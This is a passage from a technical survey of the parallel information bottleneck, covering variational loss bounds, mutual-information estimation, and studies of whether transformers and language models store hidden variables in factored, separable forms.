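According to *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert, 2017), researchers had developed the bottleneck mainly for discrete variables with few possible values and for jointly Gaussian variables, where the best mappings are linear. The activations of a trained network usually fit neither case.

Suppose we record a layer's activations for 10,000 inputs. The 10,000 vectors will almost certainly all differ, so each row of the table p(y|m) is estimated from a single input and gives that input's label probability 1. The estimate of I(M;Y) then equals the entropy of the labels, even if the labels are random. Coarse rounding doesn't solve this, because rounding each of 1,000 units to two levels still leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

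In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged, the pattern of active and inactive units provides another discrete description. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows that inputs with the same pattern can have different activations and that, beyond the first layer, inputs with the same activations can have different patterns. Factoring the patterns is therefore a different problem from factoring the activations.

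### Infinite information and the choice of noise

A continuous variable can hold unlimited information because each additional decimal place adds more. If T is an exact copy of a continuous M, I(T;M) is infinite. If T is a rounded copy, halving the rounding step adds about 1 bit per dimension to I(T;M).

Noise has a similar effect. Suppose M has 1,000 independent Gaussian units with standard deviation 1, and T is M plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each unit contributes ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits. With σ = 0.1, T holds about 3,300 bits about M, and with σ = 0.01 about 6,600, although the network is the same. A figure for the information in a continuous layer therefore means little without the noise level or rounding step.

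Noise in the components makes the compression terms finite, but I(M;Y) can still be infinite. This happens when Y = M or when Y is a continuous input that M preserves exactly. The lost information is then infinite too, however good the components are. One remedy is to define Y as M plus noise of a stated size, so that finer details don't count. For a discrete Y, such as a class label or the next word, I(M;Y) is finite because it cannot exceed H(Y).

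Without noise in the components, the compression penalty has almost no effect on what they store. Abdelaleem and colleagues show that the penalty then grows with the number of dimensions and the resolution, but hardly depends on the details of a smooth mapping. As a result, only the number of dimensions still enforces compression.

### A loss that a network can minimise

The trainable version has three networks. Two **encoders**, q(t1|m) and q(t2|m), turn an activation vector into noisy components, and a **decoder**, q(y|t1,t2), predicts Y from both. The β objective,

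I(T1;M) + I(T2;M) − β I(T1,T2;Y),

contains two quantities that are hard to compute: the overall distribution of each component, and the true forecast of Y from the pair. The usual solution is to replace both with approximations that can only make the objective look worse than it is.

For the compression terms, choose a fixed distribution r(t1), called the **prior**. The average divergence of the encoder's output from the prior is

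average D(q(t1|m) || r(t1)) = I(T1;M) + D(q(t1) || r(t1)),

where q(t1) is the overall distribution of T1. The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(T1;M). It is exact if the prior matches q(t1).

For the captured information, any decoder gives a lower bound, as the learned forecasts did on held-out data:

I(T1,T2;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average log q(y|t1,t2).

H(Y) is a constant, so training can ignore it. Putting the bounds together gives the loss

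**L = average [D(q(t1|m) || r(t1)) + D(q(t2|m) || r(t2)) − β log q(y|t1,t2)].**

L − βH(Y) is never below the true objective. The earlier proof that updates never raise the score used the same kind of substitution, but gradient descent adjusts all three networks a little at a time, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Most implementations use Gaussian encoders. For each m, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of T1, and the program computes T1 = μ + σε, where ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise. Written this way, the sample changes smoothly with μ and σ, so gradients can pass through it. With a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence for one input is

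½ Σ (σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats,

summed over coordinates. A **nat** is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.

If Y is continuous, the decoder is often a Gaussian with fixed variance s². Its log-probability is −(squared error)/2s² plus a constant, so the loss depends only on the ratio β/s². The β values of two studies are comparable only if both assumed the same variance and scaled Y the same way.

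### How loose the storage bound can be

The storage bound can be far above the amount of information actually stored when that information is binary. Suppose T1 has one coordinate and records the half of the four-state memory as +1 or −1, with noise of 0.1. It stores 1 bit, but the formula gives 2.31 nats, or 3.33 bits, because a single broad Gaussian fits two narrow peaks poorly. With noise of 0.5, the formula gives only 1.18 bits, while T1 still stores 0.91 bits. Training with this Gaussian prior therefore favours noisier components even when the underlying distinction is sharp.

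A prior with two peaks would remove most of the gap. Kolchinsky and colleagues estimate the distribution of T from the encoded training examples, with a Gaussian around each one, so they don't have to choose a prior. Their bound becomes exact when the examples form well-separated clusters, but a batch of n examples requires about n² operations instead of n. *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (2025) objects more broadly that replacing the two distributions with independent approximations may relax the problem more than necessary.

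### Where one component ends and the other begins

The standard choice of prior and noise has a more serious consequence for the parallel version. Applying the identity for the overlap to the two storage bounds gives

sum of the two bounds = I(T1,T2;M) + I(T1;T2) + D(q(t1) || r(t1)) + D(q(t2) || r(t2)).

The loss therefore still penalises overlap between the components. But a standard Gaussian prior has independent coordinates, so the last two terms also penalise dependence among the coordinates within each component, at the same rate.

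If every coordinate also has its own independent noise, the loss does not depend on which coordinates belong to T1 and which to T2, because the divergences add up and the decoder reads all the coordinates together. Two five-dimensional components have the same loss as a single ten-dimensional variable in the ordinary bottleneck, and swapping a coordinate of T1 with one of T2 does not change the loss, provided the encoders are flexible enough.

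Trainable priors that allow dependence within a component make the grouping matter, because only dependence between components then adds an extra penalty. They also allow the lopsided solution again, which the table version ruled out by limiting the number of values. Limiting the number of dimensions is a much weaker constraint, since one real number with little noise can encode many distinct values.

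The closest equivalent of the original method is therefore a pair of discrete components with a few values each. If each component has four values, for example, the encoder outputs four probabilities per component, and the program can sum over all 16 pairs instead of sampling. Averaging q(t1|m)q(t2|m) over many inputs gives the joint table of T1 and T2. The compression terms and the overlap follow directly from this table, so only the forecast of Y still needs a bound.

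A storage penalty also cannot determine which facts an encoder keeps. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves this with an input made of two independent fair bits, C and N. An encoder that keeps only C and one that keeps only N both store 1 bit about the input, so any penalty based only on that total is the same for both. But for someone who already knows C, the first encoder provides 0 new bits and the second provides 1. The choice between them has to come from Y or from a further constraint.

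### Estimating the overlap

Training on the β objective requires no separate estimate of I(T1;T2), because the compression terms already include it. Training on the γ objective does, because γ I(T1;T2) is an explicit term. With either objective, the user needs an estimate after training to report how independent the components are.

For continuous components, a common approach is to train a further network, the **critic**, which gives each pair (t1,t2) a score S. It learns to give high scores to pairs from the same input and low scores to shuffled pairs, in which t2 comes from a different input. The estimator known as MINE uses the inequality

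I(T1;T2) ≥ average S over real pairs − log (average e^S over shuffled pairs).

This is a lower bound, which suits a method that increases the information, but the γ objective is meant to reduce it. The encoders can then lower the estimate by making the dependence harder for the critic to detect, without removing it. An upper bound is safer, and the identity gives one as the sum of the two storage bounds minus a lower bound on I(T1,T2;M). This upper bound can be loose because the gaps in all three bounds add up.

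*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains why older methods of estimating mutual information fail on large vectors. If each variable has a range A and the finest relevant detail has size a, the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where K is the total number of dimensions. With ten distinguishable levels per variable and 20 dimensions, that means far more than 10²⁰ samples. Critic-based estimators can do better, but they also make errors. InfoNCE, which trains the critic to pick the true partner out of a batch, gives estimates no higher than the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for 128 examples. SMILE, a version of MINE that clips extreme scores, tended to overestimate when the true information was high.

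They found that neural estimates could be reliable if the dependence between the variables had only a few underlying dimensions. In one set of tests with 500 observed dimensions, as few as 256 samples were enough. Their protocol stops training early, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data to detect bias, and reports a confidence interval.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared older nearest-neighbour methods, critics, and estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise. They found "no universal winner", since each class beat the others in some settings. They also list general obstacles, including sensitivity to small injections of noise and a data requirement that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

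These results favour estimating I(T1;T2) over estimating the information in a whole layer. The components can have few dimensions and their overlap should be small, so the estimate avoids the worst problems of high dimensionality and high information. It is still hard to distinguish a small overlap from zero, but shuffled data provide a baseline.

### Steps for a frozen model

To factor a layer of an already trained model, the user keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only the encoders and the decoder.

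1. **Record the data.** Run the model on many inputs and save each activation vector m with its target y. Set some inputs aside for testing.
2. **Fix the target.** Choose Y and, if it is continuous, state the noise level below which details don't count. If Y is the model's output, save the full set of output probabilities, because they are less noisy than a single sampled answer.
3. **Choose the components.** Set their number, their values or dimensions, the form of the noise, and the prior.
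4. **Train.** For each batch, compute t1 and t2 with separate noise, compute L, and adjust the encoders and decoder. The separate noise keeps the components conditionally independent given M.
5. **Vary the settings.** Repeat the training for several values of β and several random starts.
6. **Measure on the held-out inputs.** H(Y) minus the decoder's average prediction error gives a lower estimate of the captured information. Train a new decoder for each component on its own, because the joint decoder never learned to work with one of them missing. Then estimate the overlap.
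7. **Compare with the whole layer.** Train an unrestricted decoder from M to Y. The difference between its error and the pair's error estimates the lost information.

For example, suppose Y has four equally likely classes, and so carries 2 bits of information. If the average error is 0.5 bits for the pair's decoder and 0.3 bits for the unrestricted decoder, the pair captures at least about 1.5 bits and loses about 0.2. The 0.2 is an estimate because either decoder may have failed to extract some of the available information. These figures describe what the layer contains, and further tests are needed to find out whether the model uses it.

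### The deep variational framework

Abdelaleem and colleagues built a general version of this approach. The user draws an encoder graph and a decoder graph, then looks up each arrow's bound in a library of standard terms. Many existing methods are special cases, including the **variational autoencoder**, which compresses an input into a noisy component and reconstructs the input from it.

The paper's main new method is a neural version of the symmetric bottleneck, with one component for each of two variables, and it also reconstructs each variable from its component. The test used pairs of images of the same handwritten digit, one rotated and rescaled at random and the other with a noisy background. None of the methods used labels during training. Afterwards, a classifier was trained with labels to predict the digit from the components. The table gives each method's best accuracy over the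 settings tried.

| Input to the classifier | Noisy images, linear classifier | Rotated images, linear classifier | Noisy images, neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 90.8% | 57.8% | 92.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.3% | 84.4% | 98.4% |
| Symmetric bottleneck | 97.8% | 92.9% | 98.3% |

The symmetric bottleneck had the highest accuracy with a linear classifier, but on the noisy images this advantage disappeared with a neural classifier. Its components probably held no more information about those digits than the autoencoder's, but in a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. It also needed fewer dimensions and less data. On the noisy images, it reached 95% of its best accuracy with eight dimensions, compared with 64 for the autoencoder. Each doubling of the training data cut its errors by about 21%, compared with 13% for the autoencoder.

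On a harder set of colour photographs in 100 classes, a simple convolutional version reached 23.8% on the noisy images, compared with 13.9% for the autoencoder. A larger version reached 58.6% on the standard photographs. That result is weak evidence about compression, because the network started from a model that had already reached 61% and was trained with the compression terms weighted at zero.

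The framework's **private latents** come closest to the parallel case. Each image gets a second component, so the rotated image X has a shared component Z and a private component W. Both compress X, and the decoder reconstructs X from the two together, as in a parallel bottleneck where X is both the compressed variable and the target. But Z must also be informative about the other image, which has only the digit in common with X. Z therefore holds the digit, and W holds the rotation and scale. When the components had only two dimensions, the private ones still held a little information about the digit.

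The library contains every term that the parallel loss needs, including those for two encoders of one variable and for a decoder that takes two components as input. Abdelaleem and colleagues don't name the parallel case or test it without a second variable. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how well it would work on a single layer, where no paired observation indicates which information is shared. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) develops the symmetric version further for data from dynamical systems.

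### Adding a component to those already learned

Another way to settle what belongs where is to fix one component in advance. He and Toyoizumi (2023), in *Progressive Interpretation Synthesis*, first train a network on a labelled task, such as recognising digits, and keep the resulting representation as T1. They then train T2 to supply whatever else is needed to reconstruct the input X, while storing as little as possible. In the notation used here, T2 minimises

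I(T2;X) − β I(T1,T2;X), with β above 1.

(He and Toyoizumi instead put a weight γ on the compression term. This γ corresponds to 1/β here and is unrelated to the γ objective.) This is the same problem as updating T2 with T1 held fixed when M and Y are both the input, so the method again pushes information that T1 already contains out of T2.

For handwritten digits, a network used to predict T1 from T2 detected less than 0.14 bits of shared information once the compression weight exceeded 0.0005. A better predictor might have detected more. Varying the coordinates of T2 changed the style of the reconstructed image but not the digit.

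For each new task, the method adds a bottleneck that reads from every existing component. The number of bits it takes from each indicates where the task's information comes from. Deciding whether a digit was even or odd took 1.01 bits from the digit component and 0.003 from the remainder, compared with theoretical values of 1 and 0. Predicting the total amount of ink took 2.16 bits from the digit component and 2.95 from the remainder. The method then moved the ink information into its own component. This reduced the correlations between the amount of ink and the five coordinates examined in the remainder from 0.08–0.49 to 0.001–0.19.

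He and Toyoizumi also used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The network first learned position, colour and material, then had to choose which of four pictures contained a particular kind of object. The table shows the bits per object taken from each source, with the theoretical requirement in brackets.

| Object to find | Position | Colour | Material | Remainder | Correct |
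|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green metal | 0 (0) | 0.50 (0.54) | 0.99 (1.00) | 0 (0) | 99.3% |
| Small yellow | 0 (0) | 0.49 (0.54) | 0 (0) | 1.01 (1.00) | 99.2% |
| Red cube | 0 (0) | 0.55 (0.54) | 0 (0) | 1.28 (0.92) | 95.8% |
| Large sphere | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.45 (0.65) | 99.4% |

The network used the right sources in every case. The amounts of information it used were close to the theory for features it had already learned, but less accurate for the remainder. Finding red cubes took 0.36 bits more than it should have. He and Toyoizumi saw a similar excess with the digits, which they attributed to the imperfect variational bottleneck and reduced by retraining the remainder alongside the new task. The large-sphere figure is too low, either because the measurement missed some information or because the network could choose the right picture without classifying every object perfectly.

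After learning to find small yellow objects, the network formed a new component for size without any size labels. Changing that component made small objects large and large objects small in the reconstructed images.

For a frozen model, this approach suits a user who already knows one thing the layer represents and wants to find out what else it represents. The result depends on the order of the tasks. The parallel bottleneck treats its components symmetrically and can revise both, but it has no task to give either one a meaning.

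### Separate inputs instead of one shared state

The **distributed information bottleneck** has a very similar formula but solves a different problem. It starts with several inputs, X1 to Xk, and compresses each one separately. Written in the same form as the β objective, it minimises

Σ I(Ti;Xi) − β I(T1,...,Tk;Y).

Each component can read only its own input. In the parallel bottleneck, every component reads the whole of M.

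In *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, Murphy and Bassett (2022) use the method to find which parts of an input matter. One test used a logic circuit with ten yes-or-no inputs and one output. As they tightened the bottleneck, the method first dropped two inputs and later others, until only input 3 remained, which passed through the fewest gates on its way to the output. A search of all 1,023 non-empty sets of inputs confirmed that every set the method had chosen was the most informative of its size.

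Suppose the four-state memory consists of two physical switches. One records the half, and the other records whether the half and colour match in a particular way. Y is the colour. The distributed bottleneck has to keep both switches, which takes 2 bits, because neither switch alone reveals the colour. A component of the parallel bottleneck can read both switches and store only the colour, which takes 1 bit.

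The distributed version therefore suits a user who wants to know which units or parts of a network carry information about Y, while the parallel version suits one who suspects that the meaningful features are spread across units. The two can also be combined. To measure how much information a new task uses from each existing component, He and Toyoizumi use a distributed bottleneck whose inputs are the components.

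### Bottlenecks on language models

Researchers have applied other bottleneck methods to language models. *FlowNIB* (2025) compares models that read text in one direction with models that read in both. It describes the classical method as difficult to apply directly because of the high-dimensional integrals. FlowNIB's training objective shifts gradually from preserving the input to predicting the output. The method also divides its information estimates by the square of a measure of effective dimension, so the results are not in bits.

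*IBCircuit* (2026) looks for circuits, the parts of a language model that perform a particular task. It attaches trainable bottleneck weights to parts such as attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word's representation separately. Training keeps the most informative parts and suppresses the rest. Like the distributed bottleneck, this method selects among parts that the architecture already defines, rather than splitting one activation vector into new, independent variables.

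No published study appears to have used the parallel information bottleneck on a large language model. The choice of Y would be especially important there. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a model's representations can keep information irrelevant to its prediction, and that residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, tend to inhibit compression. With a narrow Y, such as the model's choice among a few possible answers, the components could exclude the irrelevant information, and I(M;Y) would stay finite.

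## Do trained networks factor their own representations?

The parallel bottleneck can find independent components in a layer even if the network does not keep them apart, because the encoders may do all the separating. Researchers have studied whether trained networks already store different things separately, mostly by training small networks on artificial data with known hidden parts and then examining how the activations are arranged.

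### Belief states

A language model predicts the next **token**, usually a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. If a hidden process produces the tokens, the best prediction depends on the **belief state**, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

One process used in these experiments has three hidden states. At each step it stays where it is 70% of the time and moves to each of the other two states 15% of the time. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state 60% of the time and each of the other two symbols 20% of the time. An observer who knows these rules starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After seeing a 0, the observer's belief is 60%, 20% and 20%. A second 0 changes it to about 73%, 13% and 13%, whereas a 1 would change it to about 32%, 51% and 17%.

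When three probabilities add up to 1, any two determine the third, so each possible belief is a point in a triangle. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues reported that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, reproduce this geometry. A linear map from the activations recovers the observer's belief.

### Joint and factored forms

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when several hidden processes run at once. A network could store its beliefs about them in two forms.

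Two independent hidden switches are up with probabilities p and q. The **joint representation** has one entry for each combination of positions: pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). These entries add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. The **factored representation** stores p and q in separate directions, so it needs only two dimensions.

In general, the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of states, while the factored form adds up the free numbers for each process. If process n has dₙ states, the two forms need

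joint: d₁ × d₂ × ... × d_N − 1 dimensions

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + ... + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

The two forms also differ in how the activations move when p changes. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the first joint entry by 0.6q, so the size of the change depends on the other switch. In the factored form, raising p by the same amount produces the same displacement regardless of q.

As long as the beliefs about the switches are independent, both forms hold the same information. Adding the first two joint entries gives p, and the joint entries can be computed from p and q by multiplication. Every mutual information involving M is therefore the same for both forms, and a parallel bottleneck with sufficiently flexible encoders would find equally good components in either. Researchers have to look at the geometry of a network's activations to find out which form it uses.

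The factored form loses information only when the beliefs are correlated. For example, if an observer knows that the switches match but not which way they point, p and q are both 0.5, the same values as for an observer who knows nothing about the switches.

### An experiment with five hidden processes

Shai and colleagues combined five processes. Three were copies of the three-state process above, each with three possible symbols. The other two had four symbols each and came from a more general class that uses a three-dimensional vector instead of a list of state probabilities. Beliefs about these two processes also vary in two dimensions.

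At each step, the five symbols together determined a single token. There were 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brought the total to 433 tokens. The tokens were arbitrary numbers, so the network couldn't tell from a token's number which five symbols it stood for. It had to learn this from the statistics of the sequences, which were eight tokens long in the main experiment.

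The joint form would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored form in 5 × 2 = 10. Activations never lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, so Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of their variance. By this measure, the joint form has about 135 dimensions and the factored form still has 10.

The main network was a transformer with four layers and 120 numbers in its internal state at each position. Its activations needed about 100 dimensions at the start of training. The number fell below 10 early on and later settled at 11. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five processes.

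The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint form, so its result alone doesn't show that training favors the factored form. A network with 480 dimensions is stronger evidence, because it had enough room for the joint form and still used something close to the factored one. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

To find where each process was represented, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process at a time while holding the other four sequences fixed, then found the main directions in which the activations changed. The five sets of directions needed 14 dimensions when counted separately, while all the data together needed 12, so the sets were nearly but not completely orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

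The separation began before the first transformer layer. A network first converts each token into a vector, and after training these vectors had about 12 important dimensions. This matches the number needed to represent each process's symbols separately. The three processes with three symbols need two dimensions each, and the two with four symbols need three each, for a total of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

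These counts depend on variance, which is not the same as information. A direction with little variance can still carry a precise distinction if there is little noise, so the remaining 5% of the variance could contain some information about combinations. The experiment shows that the factored form accounts for most of the variance in the activations, but it doesn't rule out that the network also stores other information.

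### What happens when factoring loses information

The processes in the first experiment did not affect each other. The factored form can also be exact when they do, as long as observing the tokens does not make the beliefs about different processes correlated. Shai and colleagues tested this with a chain of processes, in which the rules for each later process depended on symbols from earlier ones. The network again used about 10 dimensions.

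They then replaced some tokens at random without marking which ones, which breaks the condition. If a token implies a very unlikely symbol for one process, the observer should suspect that the whole token is noise and give less weight to what it implies about the other four. The beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information that would improve predictions.

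Within hundreds of training steps, networks trained on these noisy sequences still went through an early phase in which they used about 10 dimensions. When the noise affected 5% of tokens or fewer, the networks stayed close to the factored form. With 10% or more, they gradually used more dimensions and their predictions improved. Even when half the tokens were noise, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

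Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. A more general tendency to learn the strongest and simplest relations first might explain the early phase equally well, because the strongest relations in these data are within each process. Either explanation would be a reason to expect a real network to begin with separate parts.

The result held less clearly for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a state forward. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, like the transformer, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps, spread their variance about as widely with only 32 units. Linear regression still recovered all five beliefs in every network tested. A recurrent network with 256 units had room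 for the joint form, but its representation was also closer to the factored form.

### Two kinds of conditional independence

The experiments by Shai and colleagues and the parallel bottleneck both rely on conditional independence, but they condition on different variables. In the experiments, the hidden states of the processes are independent given the observed tokens, which is a property of the data. In the parallel bottleneck, T1 and T2 are independent given M by construction, whatever the data.

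Independence given the tokens, like the bottleneck's condition, does not rule out overlap. Suppose T1 is the network's belief about one process and T2 its belief about another. In the first experiment, the two beliefs are independent at any position because they come from unrelated symbol sequences. In the chain, an early symbol can affect both beliefs, so knowing one can help predict the other. The parallel bottleneck would penalise this overlap and might select components that do not correspond to the original processes.

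Shai and colleagues knew the five processes in advance and looked for them using regression and measures of variance, not the parallel bottleneck. They say that finding such subspaces without knowing the factors will require new, unsupervised tools. The parallel bottleneck is one candidate, though its usual Gaussian version would not favor the correct grouping of ten coordinates into five pairs.

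### Splitting a world model into modules

The chain experiment draws on a theory of when a complicated process can be divided. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) study world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. They describe such a model as a **transducer**, a machine with a hidden memory that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs.

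Their algorithm looks for a small group of outputs and hidden variables that can form a module, with the other observed variables as its inputs. If the group really is a module, its current memory contains everything from the past that matters for its future, once the current and later inputs are known. The test adds up, over all time steps,

I(future memory and outputs; past | current memory, current and later inputs).

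The sum must be zero. It measures what a supposedly sufficient summary leaves out, like the lost information in a bottleneck. When the hidden variables are unknown, we can use a second measure to check whether past outputs contain information about future inputs beyond what past inputs provide. If they do, the proposed direction from input to output must be wrong.

Boyd and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an imaginary Mars rover:

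1. The camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so the image and position form a navigation module.
2. Neither the battery nor the internal temperature can be separated alone, because heating uses the battery and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. Together they form a second module.
3. Light and outside temperature depend on the weather but not on the rover's commands, so they form a third.
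4. The motor and heater commands remain as the source of inputs.

A planner that only needs to reach a destination on a sunny day can then use the navigation module alone. When the rover is parked at night, the planner can ignore navigation but needs the weather module and the combined battery and temperature module.

This method divides variables that someone has already named, as the distributed bottleneck does. It allows one-way dependence between modules, while the parallel bottleneck penalizes any dependence between components. Several groups may qualify at the same step, so the result may not be unique. Boyd and colleagues give proofs and examples but no tests on trained networks, and they warn that the measures can be intractable because they require probabilities over long histories.

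### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training often produces the opposite of a factored representation. According to their **fractured entangled representation** hypothesis, a network may learn the same concept several times in disconnected pieces, and the pieces may interfere with unrelated abilities.

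Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running it over every position produces the whole picture. Plotting an internal unit's activation at every position shows what that unit contributes.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would be parents of the next generation. The users had no fixed target, and one line of descent eventually produced a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures looked identical.

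The networks were very different internally. The bred network had symmetry in its early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without altering the rest of the skull. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output layer, and changing a weight usually produced meaningless distortions. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

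The trained network might have a tidy representation in directions that do not line up with individual units, so Kumar and colleagues tried the main directions of variation in the activations and also changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred network continued to change in meaningful ways.

They suspect that the order of learning matters. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, so later changes could build on it. Gradient descent, by contrast, was fitting the finished picture from the start. An earlier experiment supports this explanation, because the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced larger and less economical networks when it had to reproduce a fixed image.

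The evidence from large models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen items in a list of numbers but not in a sentence. Such failures suggest that a model does not apply one general procedure everywhere, but they do not show how it stores information. These models are also old, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might eventually produce unified representations.

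The results from the skull and the five-process experiment do not directly contradict each other. Kumar and colleagues expect the worst fracturing where training examples are sparse, whereas Shai and colleagues trained on a vast number of sequences in which the factors appeared in every combination. Shai and colleagues measured how activations are arranged at one point in a network, while Kumar and colleagues looked at how the weights build up an output, so both findings could hold for the same network. It could have neatly separated activations and still use several redundant procedures to compute them.

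The parallel bottleneck would not settle the matter, for the same reason that it cannot distinguish the joint form from the factored one. If a layer in each skull network still determines the pixel's position, the two layers hold the same information, no matter how tangled one of them is. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two fractured representations can be equivalent on observed data but give different results when someone intervenes.

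### Tests on language models

Direct tests on pretrained language models began to appear in 2026. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) gave ten models documents in which the language switched between English and German every three sentences and the topic changed every four. The models had to track two independent timers, the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. Most of the models had 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest had 7 billion.

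For each timer, Zhang and Marin-Llobet averaged the middle-layer activations at each of three timer values. These averages define a plane, which they removed from the activations. They then trained a new linear decoder to see how well it could still read each timer. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Timer to read | Nothing removed | Its own plane removed | The other timer's plane removed |
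|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing one timer's plane therefore did little damage to the other timer. But the planes were not orthogonal, meeting at an angle of about 54 degrees, compared with about 80 for unrelated planes, even though the timers were independent. A decoder limited to the topic plane could predict the language timer 17 percentage points better than chance, though planes fitted to shuffled labels also gave about 11 points.

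A second test checked whether changing one timer moves the activations in the same way regardless of the other timer's value, as the factored form requires. Departures from this rule made up 10% of the variation among the average activations for the nine combinations of timer values. If the effects of the two timers were perfectly additive, sampling noise alone would produce about 5%. Shuffled labels gave about 50%. So the models were close to the factored form but did not match it exactly.

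The separation persisted in models with up to 14 billion parameters and for timers with up to 51 values, though it became slightly weaker with more values. It was less complete in ordinary dialogues, where removing the other timer's plane did 13% as much damage as removing the timer's own. Shifting the activations changed what the decoder read but had no consistent effect on the model's output, so the model may not use these planes.

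*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions that distinguish correct from incorrect answers on three sets of questions. Across five models, no two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most similarities were within 0.17 of zero. This is evidence against a single general direction for correctness, but weaker evidence for separate factors, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

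Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested belief states on more realistic data than artificial tokens. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states slightly influenced its choice of words, and Jerpelea trained a small transformer on that text. A linear readout identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. The result supports the idea of belief states, but the experiment planted only one variable, so it didn't test whether a network represents several variables separately.

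### Many rare features or a few independent variables

The most common unsupervised tool for this work is the **sparse autoencoder**. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

This design follows from the idea of **superposition**, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) explain in *From superposition to sparse codes*. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by adding their directions together. For instance, the activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball are close to the sum of the activations for a picture of each. If only a few concepts are present at once, it may be possible to work out which ones contributed to the sum.

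In one example from *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), the autoencoder turned 2,048 activations in a Qwen model into 8,192 features, with 128 active at a time. On one dataset, 99.5% of the features' correlations were smaller than 0.1, compared with 20.8% for the original activations.

Low correlation between rare features does not make them independent. On average, each of those features is active 1/64 of the time. Suppose a variable has 64 equally likely values and a separate feature marks each value. No two features can be active together, so they are dependent, but the correlation between any two is only −0.016. Their multi-information is 1.43 bits, because their individual entropies add up to 7.43 bits while the variable has only 6. A parallel bottleneck could store the same 6 bits in two independent eight-valued components.

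Sparse features are a better choice when a layer can represent thousands of concepts and each input contains only a few, because a small number of components could not represent each one separately. The parallel bottleneck is better suited to variables that always have some value, such as position, time, language or beliefs. A belief about a three-state process can vary across a whole triangle, and an autoencoder may need several features to cover it. Shai and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some features in sparse autoencoders are active so often.

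It may be possible to combine features into larger parts afterwards. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups features whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, then fits a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent to each group. In a small transformer trained on five hidden processes with 432 tokens, this method recovered all five without supervision, but the recovered beliefs accounted for only 61% of the variance in the true ones on average. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also looks for subspaces instead of single directions.

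Levinson then applied the method to 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B, a language model with no known list of factors. Thirteen groups of features looked promising. A triangle could appear just because each feature covers a different region, so Levinson tested whether position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature. Five groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, while none of three randomly assembled control groups passed either. The most convincing group appeared to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. Pushing activations towards a chosen corner changed the text as intended 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best control group. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

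## Are the components found the only possible ones?

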